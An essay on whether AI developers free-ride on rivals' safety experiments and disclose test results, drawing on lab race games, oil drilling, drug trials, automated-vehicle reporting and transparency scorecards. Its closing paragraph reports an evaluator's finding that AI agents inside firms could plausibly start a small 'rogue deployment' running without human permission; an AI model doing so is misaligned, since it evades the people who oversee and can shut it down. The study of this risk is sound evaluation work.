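With these payoffs, a person alone should keep trying the risky option until the chance that it is good falls to 23%. Two people who cooperate should continue until it falls to 10%. Hoelzemann and Klein looked at the range just above 23%, where a person alone should still experiment but a person with a partner might prefer to let the partner do it. In this range, pairs who could learn from each other chose the risky option 51% of the time, compared with 78% for pairs who couldn't. The figures for groups of three were almost the same.

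Not all of this was calculated free-riding. People who could learn from each other also experimented less earlier in the game, when the odds were good enough that everyone should have been experimenting. In pairs, their experimentation rate was 68%, against 90% for people who could not learn from each other. The gap was larger in the range where theory predicts free-riding, but the difference was statistically clear only in pairs.

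People also took turns experimenting. When they could learn from each other, exactly one member of a pair was experimenting 63% of the time before the first success, compared with 20% when they could not.

Even with free-riding, pairs who could learn from their partners earned 20% more than those who couldn't, and groups of three earned 45% more. Hoelzemann and Klein calculate that a pair that free-rides as theory predicts should still get at least 71% of what it could gain by sharing information and cooperating fully. So free-riding on a rival's release may be a smaller problem than firms learning nothing from each other, at least when a trial harms nobody else.

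In *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab*, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2016) made it clear which of two players should go first by giving one a cheaper trial. Players still held back strategically to learn from each other. They also experimented too little overall, which Boyce et al. attribute partly to decision error.

People may also enter a market just to see what it is like. Chernulich, Horowitz and colleagues (2021), in *Entry and exit decisions under public and private information*, had 83 people in Australia choose between a constant payoff and a fluctuating one that was higher on average. Some could always see the fluctuating payoff, while others saw it only when they chose it. Simulated players stayed out slightly more when they couldn't see the payoff from outside, but real people stayed out more when they could. The participants had no rivals to free-ride on, but the result fits the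 idea that a firm has less reason to release a system if it can learn what it wants to know without entering the market.

### When the players share the reward

An experiment in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025) suggests the opposite. It paired 384 students in Amsterdam and gave each pair a project with an even chance of being good. In each of two stages, a student could invest up to €2 in the project. A breakthrough paid both partners €13, regardless of who had invested.

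Students invested more when their partner could see how much they put in, although theory predicted the opposite. A partner who sees a large investment produce nothing should be discouraged and invest less in the second stage, so students should invest less in the first. The predicted first investment was 34% of the budget when partners couldn't see it and 10% when they could. Students also invested more in a joint project than in separate ones, even though a breakthrough paid both partners in either case.

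Brütt tested several explanations. The students did become more pessimistic after a failure and expected their partners to do the same. The best explanation seems to be that the students were trying to lead by example and set a norm of high investment. Brütt also cites a 2020 experiment by Kwon in which groups kept experimenting at worse odds than theory predicts.

AI developers competing for the same customers are more like the players in Sydney, who each kept their own winnings, than the partners in Amsterdam. But developers would share the benefit of some safety work, such as a common test for sabotage. If they behaved like Brütt's students, letting each firm see what the others contribute could increase the total contributed. I would not count on this, because the students were not also competing with their partners for customers.

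### A race between two pretend companies

In the experiments described so far, nobody gains by being ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which 340 people recruited online completed. Each participant played a company competing with one other, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice for that round.

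A Safe move took the company forward 1 step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level.

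Only a player who won or tied the race could suffer a "setback", which wiped out everything the player had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of that player's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The rules give a player a strong reason to be slightly less safe than the opponent. The table shows a player's expected earnings in a race of nine rounds, the average length. The figures follow from the payoffs and are not in the paper.

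| Expected points for one player | Cap of 10% | Cap of 60% | Cap of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One Unsafe move against a player who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe against a player who is always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A single Unsafe move wins the whole prize against a player who always plays Safe, and even with the highest cap it has only a 10% risk of a setback. With the lowest cap, the players do slightly better if they both always play Unsafe than if they both always play Safe, so the race doesn't harm them.

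This may help explain why the cap made so little difference. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted, before collecting the data, that people would be safer with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. With a 10% cap, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. That difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for players' earlier moves or even just for their age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The adjustment matters because 69% of the people in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

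Players' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played, but their opponent's last move did. After a player chose Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe in the next round were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. In the regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for such differences between pairs, the figure falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

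The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker still. After a round in which both players had been Safe, players who had fallen behind were more likely to be Unsafe, but the result was significant only when the analysis also included each player's first move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). Among players who had just been Unsafe, the estimate was reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to be Unsafe again. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and they say it shows associations, not causes. The experiment reasonably supports the conclusion that people tend to copy an unsafe rival, but the claim about falling behind needs another experiment.

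### The same race with language models

Han and Fernández Domingos also worked on a version in which language models play. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the first five rounds of 340 people's games with 60 sequences of play from each of seven models. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

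Individual models were also much more uniform than people. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, people's games covered all eleven. Every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two, both of which began with both players playing Safe. GPT-5.4-nano's average, 54%, was close to the human average, but about half its games fit none of the patterns. A researcher who checked only the average would have thought the model was a good stand-in for people.

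The opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, while the gap between the players best predicted GPT-5-nano's next move. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

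A model playing this game may not always understand it. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. They didn't report the same detailed test for the seven models in the main comparison, and stronger models would surely do better. Still, the models differ so widely that they can't stand in for human players in this kind of research, let alone for companies.

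### The missing experiment

None of these players was a firm. A developer's decision to release a system involves engineers, lawyers and investors and may put billions of dollars at stake, while a setback in the race game cost a player a little over £2. Professionals might make fewer mistakes than students, or the pressure of a real race might lead them to make more. How often people were Unsafe in the game is therefore almost useless for predicting how often AI firms will be. Comparing groups that played under different rules is more informative, because it shows which features of a situation people respond to.

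The race game also doesn't model how players learn or disclose information about safety. Players know the exact risk they are taking, have no tests to run or results to publish, and always see what their opponent did. The disclosure and experimentation games do model this, but nobody in them can win a market by moving first.

An experiment on the asymmetry between releasing and testing would need two players, each with a system that might be unsafe, who could either release it at once or run a private test and wait. The payoffs could come from Choi and colleagues' weak-test case, in which both players should wait.

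The most useful comparison would be with a second group that plays by the same rules but can't see the outcome of a rival's release until the game ends. By Choi and colleagues' formulas, a player in this group who waited while the rival released would find it too risky to follow, even after a clean test. Releasing alone would be worth 0.140, up from 0.026 when the outcome is visible, while both players waiting would be worth 0.054 to each. If the rival released, releasing too would be worth 0.070 and waiting would be worth nothing. Both players should therefore release immediately. If people wait in order to learn from a rival, hiding the outcome should make many of them stop waiting.

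An experimenter could test disclosure with two more groups, adding a third player who acts as a customer and pays more for a system that seems safer. In one group, players could choose whether to publish a test result that the computer has verified. In the other, they would have to publish any result but could choose not to pay for a test. The experimenter could then see whether customers draw the right conclusion when a player publishes nothing, whether a published result makes the rival hurry, and whether compulsory publication discourages testing.

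This wouldn't be expensive. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of players who release early would take about 90 games in each of the four groups, counting one decision per game, or 900 people in all. Paying each person £7, the most that Fernández Domingos and Han offered, would cost about £6,300.

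## Evidence from drilling, medicine and automated vehicles

Companies in other industries have faced similar choices for decades, with far more at stake than participants in laboratory experiments. When an oil company drills a well or a drug company runs a trial, it pays for an experiment whose result its rivals can often see. Researchers have records of thousands of these decisions, so they can check whether firms learn from each other's experiments and whether they delay their own to learn from others' first.

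### Oil companies waiting for their neighbours

The US government auctions the right to drill for oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico. In *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, Hendricks and Porter studied 2,255 leases sold between 1954 and 1979 in areas where nobody had drilled before. A firm lost its lease if it didn't start exploring within five years. Nearby tracts often have similar geology, so a firm can learn about its own tract from a neighbour's well.

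Waiting cost a firm little compared with what it could learn from a neighbour's well. The average drilled tract was worth $3.65 million after costs (in 1972 dollars), and a delay of three months, about the time it takes to drill a well, cost about 1% of that, or $36,500. A well cost about $1.5 million, and half of the explored tracts produced nothing worth selling. If a neighbour drilled first, the firm therefore had a roughly even chance of saving $1.5 million, an average saving of $750,000. This made it worth waiting if the firm thought its neighbour had more than about a 5% chance of drilling in the next three months. When both firms reason this way in Hendricks and Porter's model, each drills with a probability of only about 5% per quarter, and the chance that neither drills until the last quarter of the lease is about 15%.

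The records show the late rush this model predicts. In areas where the government had sold more than 20 leases in the same year, firms explored 32% of the tracts in the first year. Of the tracts still unexplored at the start of each later year, they explored 23% in the second year, 15% in the third, 17% in the fourth and 30% in the fifth. They never explored 24% of all the tracts in the study. Oil and gas prices hardly changed in real terms for most of the period, so firms probably weren't waiting for better prices.

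If the firms had coordinated, they would have finished much earlier. Hendricks and Porter suggest that the firms didn't coordinate because they interpreted seismic surveys differently and feared giving away their expertise before the next auction. AI developers have a similar reason to keep their test methods private.

The number of wells that neighbours had drilled affected a firm's decision more than the number that had found oil or gas. This fits less well with learning, because successes should matter more to a firm that is trying to learn. Hendricks and Porter think firms may have heard about successes late. Neighbours can also draw on the same pool of oil, which gives them a reason to hurry. *Strategic Decision-Making with Information and Extraction Externalities* (Lin Lawell, 2013) models this effect together with learning.

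Décaire and Wittry (2021), in *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment*, found a setting with neither problem. They studied 8,725 opportunities to drill a second shale well in Oklahoma and Louisiana from 2005 to 2020. Once a firm has a producing well on a square mile of land, it can drill a second whenever it likes, and its neighbours can't take its oil or gas. A firm was 13% less likely to drill at any given time if the number of nearby opportunities held by other firms was one standard deviation higher.

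Promising land might attract more firms, so Décaire and Wittry also used records of land that the government gave to settlers in the 1800s and early 1900s, and the result held. Where the government divided the land among more settlers, a firm today finds it harder to lease all the neighbouring sections, so it has more rivals nearby for reasons unrelated to the oil. Firms also waited more for information from skilled neighbours and from projects similar to their own. By waiting, they chose and designed projects worth 8.3% more, but the delay cost them about 7.4% of the project's value, so they gained little.

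Décaire and Wittry's study is the best evidence that firms free-ride on each other's experiments, but they chose its setting because being first brings almost no advantage there, unlike in AI. Some firms in competitive markets still prefer to wait. Décaire and Wittry quote a Volkswagen executive who praised Tesla's influence on the industry but called his own company a "second mover" in electric commercial vehicles.

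### Should oil companies have to share their results?

British rules let an oil company keep its data from an exploration well confidential for about five years. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) uses North Sea drilling records from 1964 to 1990 to estimate what would happen under other rules. Despite confidentiality, firms learned the result of a rival's well about 64% of the time.

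Hodgson first separated the two effects of sharing information. If firms had no incentive to wait for each other, they would have explored about a year and a half earlier, and the industry's surplus would have been 52% higher. If they could see all of each other's results without becoming more inclined to wait, the surplus would have been 24% higher, because they would have drilled fewer wells in areas that a rival already knew were poor.

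In practice, a disclosure rule changes both how much firms gain by waiting and how quickly they learn from each other. In Hodgson's simulations, publishing results immediately raised the industry's surplus by 28%, more than any other rule he tried. But extending confidentiality from five years to seven and a half also raised it. A compromise can therefore be worse than either more secrecy or more openness, because it gives firms something to wait for without letting them learn quickly. These results come from a model and measure the industry's gains, so they don't show how disclosure affects the risk of accidents. They do suggest that free-riding alone is a weak argument against publishing results.

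### Drug companies and their rivals' failures

In 2018 the drug company Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed in a trial. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug that worked in a similar way, and said epacadostat's failure was part of the reason. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of its own version, which it had acquired in a deal worth $1.25 billion.

In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) looked for the same reaction across 10,639 drug projects that entered phase II between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. In an average quarter, companies officially ended 1.2% of these projects. Krieger compared projects whose competitors had announced a failure in the previous six months with other projects of the same age for the same group of diseases.

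| What the failed project had in common with the company's own | Change in the rate at which companies ended their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease and same biological mechanism | +109% |
| Same mechanism, different disease | +17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No clear change |

These results fit the models in which how much one firm can learn from another depends on the correlation between their systems. A company also gains when a competitor for the same patients drops out, but on average this mattered less than the bad news about a shared mechanism. The gain was noticeable only when the company had few competitors, and the company was then less likely to give up after a rival drug that worked differently failed.

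Similar drugs might fail at about the same time even if companies learn nothing from each other. To check for this, Krieger looked only at projects too young to have finished their own first phase II trial, and found similar effects. Companies with projects in phase III, the last stage before approval, did not react to a rival's phase II failure, presumably because they had better evidence of their own.

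This study shows that companies learn from their rivals' trials, but not that they delay their own. Krieger argues that waiting is unattractive because a drug's patent keeps running during development. Companies that entered phase II after the failed competitor didn't react more strongly than those that entered before it. The prospect of learning may even encourage firms to try more. Companies with many technologically similar competitors ended projects at a 24% higher rate, which Krieger interprets as a sign that they were willing to start riskier ones.

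Firms that try new approaches may reveal the most to other firms. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* that novel drug candidates are more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successful drugs.

AI developers probably learn from each other's failures in a similar way. But a failed drug trial produces a fairly clear result that the company usually has to announce. An AI developer that finds a serious flaw in private testing can retrain the system and say nothing. Even in medicine, some failures go unannounced. Companies officially ended 37% of the projects that Krieger could follow to the end, or 51% counting projects that just stopped showing activity.

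### What a duty to report trials has achieved

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, an American law of 2007, requires sponsors of most drug and device trials after the earliest phase to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Sponsors must also post a summary of the results, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. A rule that took effect in 2017 extended the results requirement to products that regulators have not approved, although a company still seeking approval can ask for a delay. Sponsors of these trials therefore have to disclose them even if the product never goes on sale.

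In a 2008 study, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what appeared in medical journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. Doctors who read the journals therefore saw almost none of the unfavorable results that the FDA had.

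Compliance was poor at first. In 2015 Monique Anderson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that sponsors had posted results on time for only 13% of trials likely to fall under the law, and for 38% at any point in the period studied. The 2017 rule made the duties clearer. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre then examined 4,209 trials with results due by September 2019, and reported in the *Lancet* that sponsors had posted results on time for 41% and at any point for 64%. Companies did better than universities and hospitals. The FDA could impose fines of more than $10,000 a day, but it had not fined anyone when that study appeared, and it sent its first formal notice of non-compliance only in 2021.

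Registration may have achieved more than these figures suggest, because it makes changing a trial's main outcome after seeing the results harder. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After that, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same period, including improvements in ordinary treatment, which make it harder for a new drug to do better. But the drop is large enough that some of the earlier successes probably came from selective reporting.

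A registry of AI tests would make a firm's silence more informative, as Dye's model suggests, but it would be harder to enforce than a registry of drug trials. A drug trial takes years and involves hospitals and hundreds of patients, whereas an AI developer can run a thousand dangerous prompts in an afternoon without anyone outside the firm knowing. Drug companies also can't avoid registration by not testing, because they need trials to get approval, but AI developers could unless the law also required particular tests.

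### Medical devices and the cost of going first

A pioneer can also teach the regulator. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied 847 high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, whose makers applied for FDA approval between 1977 and 2007. The first device of its type took 7.2 months (34%) longer to gain approval than the first one submitted after that approval. Only the first device had this delay. For drugs, Stern found the opposite pattern, with approval taking about 2% longer for each later place in the order of entry.

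The delay probably arose because nobody had settled what evidence an application should contain, not because the technology was new. Heart devices that the FDA put in a new category took longer to approve even when the agency already knew the technology. Stern also looked at nine types of device for which the FDA published guidance after it had already approved several products. Approval times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the guidance came out.

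Later entrants benefit from precedents that the pioneer paid for. Stern estimates that the delay costs a pioneer at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a device to market. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the published version, finds that small firms are less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if they can't easily afford the delay.

Stern also found signs that some people understand the value of letting a competitor go first. On the expert panels that advise the FDA, members with financial conflicts of interest were 18% more likely to vote for a new device. This difference came from members with ties to the applicant's competitors. A possible reason is that those competitors wanted to follow with similar devices of their own.

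Pioneers still had a large advantage. On average, the first device of its type was the only approved one for 3.8 years, so a seven-month delay looks small by comparison. But pioneers may have lacked competitors for some of that time only because nobody else thought the market worth entering, and Stern's data exclude devices that never won approval.

A government that introduces compulsory safety tests for AI could leave the first developer with the work of finding out what counts as a pass, which would give other developers a reason to wait. It could reduce that work by publishing its criteria early.

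### Automated vehicles: reports that depend on the permit

Automated vehicles are the closest comparison, because they are AI systems that can injure people who never chose to use them. Developers also test them on public roads, where anyone can see them, but keep the recordings and software logs.

California requires a company with a permit to test automated vehicles to report within ten days any collision that causes injury or property damage. Once a year, the company must also report how far its vehicles drove and each "disengagement", when the automated system failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. This duty does not cover vehicles operated under a deployment permit, so the public sees less of this information as a company moves from testing to commercial service. By contrast, AI developers usually publish system cards at release.

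Driver-assistance systems fall outside California's rules for automated vehicles because a human driver remains responsible. Tesla sells one called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Its customers may take over from it many times a day, but these interventions don't appear in the state's disengagement reports. The reports also leave out tests in simulation and on private tracks.

The disengagement figures are easy to misread. A company looks worse if its test drivers are careful and take over early, and better if it tests on quiet suburban roads rather than in central San Francisco. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, argued in 2020 that the figures were a poor measure of safety. In April 2025 California proposed replacing them with reports on system failures, stalled vehicles and hard braking.

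The federal government has collected crash reports since June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered named companies to submit them. The order applies if automated driving or driver assistance was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. A version that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes. It also no longer requires them to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle was towed. The number of reported crashes could therefore fall without any change in safety.

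Differences in what companies know also affect the totals. In the first ten months or so, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, and 273 of them involved Teslas. NHTSA warned against using the figures to rank companies. The figures didn't account for how many vehicles each company had on the road or how far those vehicles drove. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers may hear about a crash only if a customer complains. A company that monitors its products well can therefore look more dangerous than one that doesn't, and any law on AI incidents would face the same problem.

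### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

The crash happened on a public street, but the most important information about the system was on Cruise's video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not shown it the part in which the car dragged the woman, but Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that connection problems had disrupted some of the showings, and that staff had relied on the video to show the dragging instead of telling officials about it. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

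Cruise's first reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, and in November it admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

The reporting rules gave the authorities grounds to punish Cruise for what it left out, though they did not make it report honestly. Losing its permits was much more serious for Cruise than the fines. Reporting works better when a regulator can demand the underlying recordings and stop the company from operating.

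Waymo, Cruise's main rival in San Francisco, carried on and expanded its paid service to Los Angeles in 2024. That resembles Krieger's finding that drug companies with few competitors are more likely to carry on after a rival using a different technology fails. But this is one case, and Waymo may have had good evidence that its cars would behave differently.

### Learning without waiting

Free-riding is well documented in oil, where a firm that waits keeps its land and loses little but time. In medicine, firms clearly learn from each other, but patents and the chance to sell for years without competitors give them strong reasons not to wait. Leading AI developers seem more like medical firms, because they can lose customers to a rival within months. They are therefore more likely to change or cancel a project after a rival fails than to postpone a release in the hope that a rival will fail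 first.

Mandatory reporting has made public many tests that companies and universities could once have kept private. It has worked least well where authorities rarely penalized failures to report, as with clinical trials, or where a company could end its duty to report by changing its permit or the legal category of its product.

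## What AI developers publish, and how far private models run ahead

AI developers began publishing system cards voluntarily, whereas drug companies register their trials because the law requires it. Until recently, hardly any law specified what a system card had to contain, so developers' publishing record is fairly good evidence of what they disclose when they have a choice. Two groups of researchers have scored that record, though neither looked only at safety tests.

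### Two scorecards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main model, including its training data, its risks and its effects on society. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other companies can build products. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) gives an average of 40 for the 2025 edition, which covers thirteen companies.

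Part of this fall comes from the researchers adding new questions to the index and scoring Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports in an article with the same title that xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored only 14 points. Neither disclosed anything about its training data, its models' risks or what it does to reduce them.

The best-known developers did better than that, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) places the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, only in the middle of the ranking. It suggests that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. This conflicts with the unravelling argument, under which a company in the middle would keep publishing to distinguish itself from those below it, because silence would always look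 like bad news.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed much more. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four such companies averaged about five times as many points as the other nine on questions about how they build their models. Business customers may be more likely to ask where the training data came from, because they could face lawsuits over it. But some of these companies, such as IBM, are well behind the leading developers, so they may have fewer valuable secrets to protect.

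The index is at best a rough guide to safety disclosure, because a company can publish long accounts of its safety tests and still lose points for not disclosing its electricity use. The models it covers are also old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists Claude 4, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3 among them. Seven companies submitted their own reports for scoring, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

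The second scorecard is more recent and focuses more on safety. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine companies in six areas. The table gives the overall grades and those for the two areas most relevant here.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
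| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B− | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | D− | F |

Eight of the nine companies got a better grade for sharing information than for assessing risk, and Meta got the same grade for both. The reviewers relied largely on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, so if a company ran a thorough test and told nobody, its risk assessment would look weaker than it was. Outsiders face the same problem in Dye's model, where they can't tell a firm that hasn't tested from one that is hiding the result. The grades therefore don't establish that the companies disclose most of what they know and that the main problem is too little testing.

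Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because it runs a wider range of tests and works with various outside testers. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades don't show how safe any particular model is, since they also cover matters such as governance. The grades also show little about when developers publish. A system card published a month after release may earn the same credit as one published on release day, but it comes too late for a customer who has already given the model access to the company's files.

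Voluntary practices can also change quickly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A company could cut back its system cards just as easily, unless a law stopped it.

### Who reads the cards

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, often talks to researchers at AI companies who read their competitors' system cards and risk reports to see how they handle problems such as monitoring. Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that competitors learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, because exchanging detailed information in private is socially and legally difficult. But the documents rarely contain enough detail for a competitor to copy a method and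 test whether it works on its own models.

A rival can probe a released model, but probing won't show how the developer trained it to behave or which safeguards failed during development. The rival needs the developer to publish that information, and developers seem to be publishing less. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that companies increasingly keep research findings internal, and connects this to commercial competition and the merging of research and product teams.

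### Five points ahead

Users can't probe unreleased models, so it matters how far ahead of public ones these models are. The best available measurement is for Anthropic, which tracks its progress with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to compare models that have taken different tests. It assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which says how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The predicted score is

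1 / [1 + e^(−α(C − D))].

Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known scores together, which puts every model on one scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model five points better should score 62% with an illustrative slope of 0.1, or 82% with a slope of 0.3. The index measures how well models do on well-specified tasks, not whether they behave safely.

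Brinton's post *If it's not safe for the public* proposes that developers use only released models for their own research. It uses a chart that METR published in November 2026 to calculate the gap between private and public models. From late February to late September, Anthropic's best internal model averaged about five points ahead of its best public one. The average rises to 5.4 after allowing for the period when Anthropic's Fable model was rolled back, and another version of the calculation gives 4.5.

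In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Mowshowitz treats 1.5 points as about a month of progress. At that rate, five points is a little over three months. Some people inside the firm probably had a longer lead, because the chart dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, and the team that built the model would have had it earlier.

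The gap between private and public models depends on how long the firm waits to release a model and how fast the technology is improving. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. A delay that now leaves the public five points behind would have left it about 2.6 points behind at the old rate. Outsiders can therefore fall further behind even if a developer never changes its release policy.

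A single score can also understate a model's lead in the skills that matter most. Mowshowitz discusses an unreleased Anthropic model, called Model 2 in the risk report, that was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't try to give it many general skills.

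Internal models may also run with weaker safeguards. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports a warning from research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning that developers have often not deployed safeguards internally. If so, a safety test of the public product could poorly predict what a related model might do inside the firm.

All these figures come from one company, Anthropic, over seven months. Anthropic gets the best grade for information sharing in the AI Safety Index, so there is no reason to assume its gap is typical.

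### What METR saw and what it could publish

The chart exists because Anthropic gave METR internal access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says their work lasted eleven weeks and amounted to about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

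METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. The AECI estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate was 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

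Someone who knew only Anthropic's released models could have misjudged how fast the firm was moving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that such a person could argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. The internal models rule that out. Anthropic had put the speed-up at about 1.7 in an earlier system card, and adding more recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

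The AECI scores were only part of METR's evidence, and apparently not the most important part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what it means.

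METR has some reasons to be lenient with the companies it examines. It acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. A METR team member had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

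A firm can withhold information without redacting anything, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of secrecy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. But the risk report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey, and only summarized the results.

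The August risk report shows how much an omission can matter. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

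In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess but left out how close and how uncertain the call was. A regulator who had only the public version would have had less reason to ask whether the models had crossed the threshold.

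Outsiders know less about the other developers' private models, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR examined whether AI agents inside these firms could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

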